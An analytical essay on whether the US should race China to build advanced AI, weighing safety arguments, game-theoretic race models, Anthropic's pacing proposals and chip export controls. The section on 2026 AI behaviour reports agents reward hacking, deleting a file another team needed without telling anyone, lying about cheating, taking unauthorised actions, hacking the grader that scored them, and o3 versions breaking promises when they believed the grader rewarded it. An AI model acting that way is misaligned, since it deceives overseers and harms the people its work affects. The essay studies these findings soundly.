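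Amodei is more confident that companies can build AI safely, and wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

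Some supporters of racing deny the danger. In September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Someone can consistently believe that AI will be immensely powerful and easy to control, but the second belief needs its own argument, and calling the danger a hoax isn't one. Trump's administration has not entirely dismissed the issue, however. According to Amodei, a White House accord on "super intelligence" recommended that the industry take steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

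### Tegmark's argument that nobody would win

Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, thinks the hawks have misunderstood what kind of race this is. In an arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. In a "suicide race", both sides lose if either one reaches the finish line. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) argues that Amodei's coalition of democracies would be running a suicide race. The argument has three premises:

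1. Developers are closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it.
2. If they build it before they can control it, it will take over by default.
3. If the US and its allies race, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety.

If these are true, the race has no national winner.

Tegmark supports the first premise by pointing out that alignment has proved harder than many researchers expected, and that AI companies spend much less on it than on making their models more capable. He also thinks most of the work that companies call alignment only trains a model not to say bad things, which might hide bad goals without removing them. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. Aschenbrenner had published one a few months earlier, but it leaves the hardest part, aligning a true superintelligence, for AI to work out.

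The first premise has looked stronger since AI began speeding up its own development. Amodei himself warned in September that this process, if left unchecked, could move too fast for developers to understand and control their systems.

The second premise is harder to establish. Tegmark quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control. Tegmark notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could take over, and disagree only in expecting to prevent it. But even without a guarantee of control, developers might end up with AI that mostly does what they want. Aschenbrenner thinks it may all be fine by default, though he would not bet on it, and points out that AI systems often generalise from their training as their developers intended. Evan Hubinger, who wrote *Alignment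 remains a hard, unsolved problem* for colleagues at Anthropic, nevertheless thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned".

Tegmark doesn't need the third premise. If the first two are true, an American project racing against nobody would still end in disaster.

His conclusion depends mostly on how likely loss of control is. If it is nearly certain, "suicide race" is a fair description. If the chance is 15%, the race is a gamble that a reasonable person might take to avoid another terrible outcome, and the decision then requires weighing one danger against the other.

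Tegmark proposes instead developing "tool AI" as quickly as possible, which he defines as AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for it, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. AGI would be delayed until its developers could quantify its safety. He gives the example of jet engines, which regulators approve only if the failure rate is below 0.0001% per hour. No treaty would be necessary at first, because a government that understood the danger would ban uncontrollable AI at home in its own interest.

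This partly answers the hawks' worry about cheating, since a government that expects a system to destroy it has no reason to build that system in secret. But Beijing would have to share that expectation. The definition also leaves regulators to work out which AI is controllable, and a rule that permits only controllable AI is useful only if they can. Even then, a general-purpose assistant that passes their test might help someone build a system that would fail it.

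### Whether a careful leader would be safer

Hawks reasonably reply to Tegmark that the United States can't prevent AGI just by declining to build it. If others will build it anyway, it is better for a careful developer to be first than a careless one.

Bauschard quotes Amodei's version from his September essay and thinks it contradicts the rest of the essay. Bauschard says that Amodei warns AI could escape human control, but then treats it as an obedient instrument of the state when he writes about China. This is only half right. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei considers both outcomes for China. He says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are preventing, and that if they got through those risks, they could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones. But he does assume there that the American companies will succeed.

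Even a careful leader may not reduce the overall danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American AGI would have a 10% chance of escaping control and a Chinese one 30%. If the US holds back and China goes ahead, the risk is 30%. If the US builds AGI first and China then builds its own, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37%, assuming the two risks are independent. Being first helps only if the leader then makes the second project safer or stops it. In this example, the risk from the Chinese project would have to fall from 30% to below about 22% for the world to be safer than if the US had held back.

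Amodei suggests that well-built AI may be one of the best defences against AI that somebody else built carelessly, and that other companies can adopt safety techniques once the leader publishes them. He also hopes that competition for staff and customers will push rivals to be more careful. He calls this a "race to the top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. This pressure probably affects OpenAI more than DeepSeek, because a Chinese lab doesn't depend on the same recruits.

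The careful-leader argument also makes it harder for anyone to stop. Suppose Anthropic thought its next model had a 20% chance of escaping its control, and a rival's had a 40% chance. A 20% risk of catastrophe is a very good reason to stop, but the argument would still imply that Anthropic should carry on. Amodei's promise to stop therefore matters most if Anthropic would keep it even when less careful rivals were close behind.

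### How AI systems behaved in 2026

Nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so the best available evidence is how well developers control their current systems. Much of that evidence concerns reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score on a task without doing what the task was for.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

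| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

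The best results support the hawks' view that developers can reduce misbehaviour when they try. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, though the figures are imprecise, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

The tracker gives much less support to the idea that an American winner would be careful. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the open-weight models include some from the Chinese labs Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Moonshot. They did badly, but the two worst models came from American companies, so which company wins may matter as much as which country does.

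Models cheat more often in tests that make cheating easier or more tempting. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The following month, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that agents in a British evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online.

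In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) describes an experiment in which telling models not to cheat reduced cheating overall but did not eliminate it. The security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models' propensity to cheat was 33.0% with no warning and 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings made four models cheat more. An instruction that usually works is good enough for many products, but it would be a poor safeguard for an army.

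Misbehaviour can also spread, which matters because the hawks expect superintelligence to work as billions of cooperating agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Agents that had seen a successful cheat also carried the behaviour over to a new problem, where 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Catching one bad agent may therefore do little to stop the cheating once others have seen what it did.

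In July 2026, a runaway swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have been catastrophic.

Most of this misbehaviour falls far short of seizing power. An agent that cheats on a test may have learned only that cheating earns a good score, and it need not have any goal beyond the task. But good behaviour may have the same explanation, which is more worrying. A model might be honest because its training rewarded honesty, and stop being honest once it expected a different reward. Ordinary tests can't distinguish this model from a reliably honest one, because the two behave identically whenever the test rewards honesty.

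*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In the honesty experiment, one copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

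| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version could behave very honestly, but mainly when it believed honesty earned the reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless differences in coding style across 14 evaluations. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over its users, developers and even a fictional European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little.

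These were unreleased versions of an older model, and they lacked the safety training that a released model gets. The increase was also weaker and less consistent on some of the coding tests, so the study doesn't show that today's products would break their promises 87% of the time. It does show that training that makes a model more capable can also make its good behaviour depend more on what it thinks will earn a reward. Aschenbrenner advised developers to avoid long trial-and-error training for as long as possible because he feared it would teach models bad goals. Højmark and colleagues note that AI companies have instead greatly expanded it.

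A government that wants to put AI in charge of weapons needs to know what the AI will do when no grader can correct it. Monitoring the model's internal activity could help where behavioural tests can't. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor used on Claude Opus 4.8, which detected signs of reasoning about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

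Anthropic has lowered its expectations of what such tools can reveal. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, announced that the team would focus on safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text was more promising, and Anthropic already used monitors based on it, but Lindsey wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This outcome fits the plan of Aschenbrenner, who predicted in 2024 that partial methods would work before a full explanation did. It is less consistent with Amodei's confidence, because he counts the ability to look inside a model among the things that keep the risk small.

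The evidence from 2026 is enough to reject the claim that the danger is a hoax. It doesn't establish Tegmark's claim that uncontrolled AGI would take over by default, because the most carefully trained agents rarely misbehaved and developers caught many of the failures in tests.

### When racing would be worth the risk

Someone who is unsure about control has to compare two disasters, authoritarian dominance and loss of control to AI. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of authoritarian dominance from 30% to 10%, because the US is more likely to win, but raises the chance of losing control from 5% to 15%, because everyone is in more of a hurry. Let *D* be how bad dominance would be and *C* how bad losing control would be. The expected losses are:

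- without racing, 0.30*D* + 0.05*C*;
- with racing, 0.10*D* + 0.15*C*.

Racing is better only when 0.10*C* is less than 0.20*D*, which means losing control (*C*) must be less than twice as bad as authoritarian dominance (*D*).

All four percentages are invented, and hawks and their critics would dispute every one of them. The inequality matters more than the inputs. In general, racing pays if *C* divided by *D* is less than the fall in the chance of dominance divided by the rise in the chance of losing control. Different beliefs about control give very different limits:

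| View of control | Fall in the chance of dominance | Rise in the chance of losing control | Racing pays if losing control is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 20 points | 10 points | less than 2 times as bad |
| Control is fairly easy | 20 points | 2 points | less than 10 times as bad |
| Control is very hard | 5 points | 50 points | less than a tenth as bad |
| A careful leader makes AI safer overall | 20 points | none | any amount worse |

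Racing reduces the chance of dominance by less in the third row because a dictator can't use an AI to dominate anyone unless he controls it. Suppose racing cuts the chance of a Chinese victory by 25 percentage points. If a victorious China had an 80% chance of keeping control of its AI, racing would cut the chance of dominance by 20 points, but if that chance were only 20%, the cut would be 5 points. Pessimism about control therefore weakens the case for racing in two ways, by raising the expected harm and lowering the expected benefit.

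People also disagree about the ratio of *C* to *D*. Aschenbrenner thinks that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI, and that superintelligence might let authoritarians dominate for billions of years. On that view, the two disasters could be about equally bad, and racing would be the better choice in the first example. Someone who equates losing control with human extinction might reply that people under a dictatorship are at least alive, and that their descendants might one day be free. That person could easily think losing control is five times as bad. But losing control could mean something less than extinction, so *C* has to be an average over everything from a damaging accident to the end of humanity.

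Amodei could fairly object that the calculation treats the risk as fixed, when developers can change it. They can then use the inequality to set a target. If losing control is five times as bad as authoritarian dominance and racing still cuts the chance of dominance by 20 points, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 4 points to the chance of losing control. Many hawks hope to keep the increase that small by building up a lead and using part of it for safety work.

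## How a lead is meant to buy time for safety

Hawks who take loss of control seriously usually see it as another reason to get further ahead. A country with a long lead can stop to fix a problem with its AI and still be in front when it starts again, whereas in a close race neither side dares to stop.

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States may need to slow down at a critical moment. It might wait six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its AI is safe, or move a large share of its compute from improving AI to aligning it. A six-month wait would leave a country with a 24-month lead still 18 months ahead, but would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. Aschenbrenner therefore expects that the United States would not wait if its lead were only two months. Running at half speed for a year would also set the country back six months.

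This subtraction assumes that the follower keeps working at its usual pace and gets nothing from the leader. A follower that is 24 months behind at that pace can catch up in 12 months if it learns to work twice as fast, perhaps by copying published methods, or immediately if it steals the model weights.

| What the follower does | Lead before the pause | Lead after a six-month pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
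| Keeps its usual pace | 24 months | 18 months |
| Doubles its pace | 12 months | 6 months |
| Steals the leader's model as the pause begins | None | 6 months behind |

The last row assumes that the thief can run the stolen model immediately and improve it as fast as the leader would. Aschenbrenner fears that China might improve it even faster by taking less care. A pause is also the worst time for a model to be stolen, because the thief can keep improving it while the leader has stopped.

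A country can't use the same months of its lead for both safety and dominance. If it is 24 months ahead, it can spend 12 of those months on safety if a 12-month lead is enough for a decisive advantage, but none if it needs all 24. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Aschenbrenner's six-month wait would use up at least half of that lead.

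### A model of the trade-off

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how teams racing to build the first powerful AI would trade safety for speed. The model works like this:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
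- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level depends on the gap *Δ* between its capability and the runner-up's:

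*s* = *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ* is larger than *e*.

The runner-up can overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − *Δ*. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − *Δ*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition.

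Suppose the gap between the leader and the runner-up is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is then 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up's expected payoff is 0.2 whether or not it overtakes the leader. If the gap grows to 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety without giving the runner-up an incentive to overtake.

The model therefore supports the hawks' claim that a large lead makes the leader safer. But the worse each side thinks it would be to lose, the bigger the lead has to be, which gives hawks a reason to worry about their own rhetoric. If enmity rises to 1, a gap of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Complete safety then requires a gap of 1, as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

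We can convert Armstrong and colleagues' measure of capability into months by supposing that a team would save 24 months if it dropped every precaution. With enmity at 1, a 24-month lead allows complete safety, a seven-month lead allows a safety level of 0.29, and a two-month lead allows 0.08. The 24 months are invented, so the results aren't forecasts, but they show how a leader might stay ahead the whole time and still take far too little care.

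Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does telling them more about each other. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The top two teams are usually closer in capability when five teams compete than when only two do, so the leader has less room for safety. When nobody knows anyone's capability, extra teams also do harm by making each team less likely to win. Each team is then less likely to suffer from its own risky design, so it has less reason to avoid cutting corners.

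Knowledge raises the danger because it lets a team see when cutting corners would help it win. A team that knows nothing about its rivals can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but a leader that sees a rival just behind it knows it could lose by being careful. One exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

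This complicates the case for letting rivals inspect each other's labs. Inspection makes an agreement easier to enforce, but without an agreement, both sides may just learn how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and they recommend reducing enmity and merging teams where possible.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that no one finds easier ways to make AI safe and that only the first AI can cause a disaster. It also assumes that the leader knows how dangerous its AI is and cares enough about safety to use its entire lead for it.

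### Whether a leader slows down

Anthropic is the best test so far of that last assumption, because it was leading the market in 2026 and its chief executive says he worries about safety. In January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). A commentary on Amodei's September essay quotes Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the company thought was missing.

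In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They said the tools for pacing automated AI research did not yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

Amodei changed his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He gives two reasons: AI's growing role in its own development, and the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack into the grader scoring them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

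His plan has three steps: evaluators inside the companies, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately and on its own, and they would check its training processes as well as its finished models. Companies in democracies would need their governments' help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

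Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not deceive people or act independently in a coherent way, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models. This is a good argument for saving a lead until systems resemble the ones that will be dangerous, though that is also when the temptation to continue will be strongest.

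Coordination among American companies matters because the leading company's lead over its American rivals may be much shorter than the country's lead over China. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the best American lab is nine months ahead of China and two months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-month pause by that lab alone would put it behind the rival but shorten the American lead over China by only two months. The lab's managers may refuse to pause even though the country would keep most of its lead. Aschenbrenner calculates the American lead as if the country had only one team.

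Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to accept evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. Their support made it a little more likely that the companies could slow down together. But agreeing with an essay requires no sacrifice, and Karpf asks whether the public should let the industry police itself at all. He thinks a few lightly regulated companies racing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes.

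### What Anthropic's delays buy

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects in areas such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

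Anthropic has delayed one training run by six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial in such a close race. If the delay set Anthropic back by the full six weeks, it would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has continued the research that will improve later training runs.

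The delay could still be worthwhile. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to make the weights harder to steal, the company improves its security and loses only a few days' progress. But because that loss is so small, the episode provides little evidence about whether a leader would give up its lead.

The second essay also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law that requires the waiting period and tests, and that allows models to be blocked if they cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day waiting period.

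| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's, and the third is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The estimates are not independent, because both sources use the AI Futures Project's model. The waiting period applies to each new model, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. It is still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

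By these estimates, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year, and Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not give him the extra year or two he wants for alignment work. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed Amodei's proposed speed to 85 km/h. If six more generations of Claude separate us from dangerous AI, the 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks.

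The estimates depend on a forecasting model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But they would have to be off by a factor of three or more for a 60-day wait to gain even one year.

### The hawks who say slowing helps China

Other hawks think even these measures go too far. President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying it would hand China a competitive advantage, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In a Washington Post column that September, Marc Thiessen argued that the real AI threat to humanity is panicking and slowing down. He quotes Chris Brose, who wants developers to be "as careful about it as humanly possible" but says "we cannot slow down".

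Brose's advice permits only precautions that take no time, such as spending more on security. Waiting for test results means slowing down. His fear that nobody could recover a lost lead is a good reason never to fall behind. But while the United States is ahead, the same reasoning implies that China can't catch up, which would give American labs months to spare. A slowdown would be disastrous if it outlasted the lead, or if it let Chinese labs start using AI to improve AI while American labs were holding back.

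Leavy, writing in the online magazine UnHerd, argues that there are two ways to win and that Amodei's plan threatens both. One is to reach superintelligence first, and the other is to publish the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. China already leads in open-weight models, since users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Such models fit badly with Amodei's plan because a developer can't withdraw one when something goes wrong.

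That is a fair objection to the plan, but it is also a problem for Leavy. If an American lab published the weights of its best model, Chinese labs would have them the same day, and the United States would have no lead in model capability, just as in the theft example. A country can try to win in either of Leavy's ways, but pursuing the second means giving up much of what it needs for the first.

Some writers who worry about China think the United States can slow AI development and still stay ahead. Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that Washington would have to make a serious effort to get China to show restraint in return. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's second essay answers concerns about China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage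 to take reasonable precautions.

One of those ways, tightening limits on China's access to chips, makes Chinese restraint harder to get. The September essay repeated Anthropic's call for such limits, and Beijing dismissed its slowdown plan as a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. From China's side, the plan looked like a proposal to slow Chinese labs much more than American ones.

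### Whether the race uses up the margin

The opposite criticism is that racing for a lead takes away the time the lead was supposed to provide. Amodei thinks Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' safety practices when it is ahead, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's racing makes others race too, and that the company could still set a good example from second place.

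Suppose a lab gains six months on its rivals, but its success prompts the industry to spend more and reach dangerous AI a year sooner. The lab can pause for six months longer than before, but everyone has lost a year of ordinary safety research. Whether this has happened depends on how much of the industry's spending is a reaction to the leader, which nobody has measured well.

China might also react to a US lead. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how Beijing would respond to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If China worked twice as fast, a 24-month lead would shrink to 12 months before the United States had used any of it for safety.

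Lifland instead objects that no achievable lead is long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He wants American labs to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that they are serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would restart development but go as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. This fallback is close to the hawks' plan, and he mainly disagrees with them about whether to try for a deal first.

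The United States cannot quickly build a two-year lead just by working faster. Suppose it starts seven months ahead and its labs work 25% faster than China's. They gain three months a year, so reaching 24 months takes more than five and a half years. If AGI is only a year or two away, most of the extra lead has to come from slowing China down.

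## The coalition of democracies and the chip lead

Hawks who want to slow China down rely mainly on denying it advanced chips, because companies in the United States and allied countries make nearly all of the best ones. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, made this the start of a larger plan in October 2024. The essay is mostly about the good that AI could do, but one section proposes an "entente" of democracies, which would work like this:

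1. The coalition secures its supply chain, builds up its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
2. It uses the resulting lead, which might be only temporary, to gain military superiority. Amodei calls this the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot, and Amodei compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
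4. Its worst adversaries become so isolated that they are better off taking the same bargain. They stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits, and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

Amodei called this strategy his "current guess" at the best approach and took its name from a forthcoming RAND paper. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would permanently keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Tegmark thinks the coalition would lose control of what it built. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he reports that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

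### How the plan developed

The next version relied almost entirely on restrictions. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, was addressed to the incoming administration. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The article urged the United States to track exports of AI hardware and keep the largest data centres at home or in its closest partner countries. Countries that China might use to get around the controls would receive American chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help Chinese AI. The incentive to join was access to better chips than China could offer.

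Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that compute is the only thing AI needs in which China meaningfully lags (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and can build over 200 times as many ships. Chhabra also wanted the rest of the world to run American models on American chips, and warned against supplying either to Chinese companies competing for the same customers.

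Anthropic described two versions of 2028 in its May 2026 paper. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its controls. American models have a growing lead of 12 to 24 months, so China doesn't get what the United States has in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese industry and the army adopt them faster, and cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries. China can spare its own older chips for these data centres because American chips are meeting demand within China.

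That last detail is a good answer to David Sacks's argument that selling chips to China helps American technology win abroad. But the two scenarios leave out some awkward possibilities. The United States might close every loophole and still have Chinese labs close behind, or it might lead by two years in models while China leads in robots and drones.

A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei again proposed offering countries benefits for joining the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking tools freely, defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences, adopt compatible safety rules, and help each other through any wave of job losses. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. Each member would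 keep full authority over its own affairs.

### How large the compute advantage is

AI companies use chips to train models, to run them for customers and to do research. OpenAI spent most of its compute on research in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A lab with more chips can train larger models, and it can also try more ideas and so find better algorithms. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips. As AI takes over more of the research, the advantage should grow, because the AI systems doing it also run on chips.

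As evidence of China's weakness, Anthropic cites projections that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made these projections in *China's AI Chip Deficit* by assuming that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, double his median assumption. With the median assumption, Huawei's output is under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

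A newer estimate from the research group Epoch AI also puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 chip output at just under 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million. This standard unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is about a seventh as powerful.

Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Much of its output so far has depended on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI thinks that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. By then Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei, down from 73 times, but it would also get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia an advantage of about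 100 to 1.

These comparisons exaggerate the American lead, because China also uses foreign chips and still has those it acquired in earlier years. Broader estimates vary a great deal:

- CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The gap in computing power would be wider, because the American chips are better.
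- AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the American advantage in compute at about five to one.
- Anthropic cites a study that gives the United States 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. This is a forecast of what would happen if Washington tightened its controls, and does not describe the present.
- Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026, if China could neither buy nor smuggle American chips.

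We can convert these ratios into time. McGuire reports that the compute used in leading training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If both countries' compute grows at that rate, a country with 1/*k* of the leader's compute will reach the leader's present level in ln *k* / ln 4.2 years.

| Estimate | American advantage | Equivalent lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS, number of chips | 3 to 1 | 9 months |
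| AI Futures Project, compute | 5 to 1 | 13 months |
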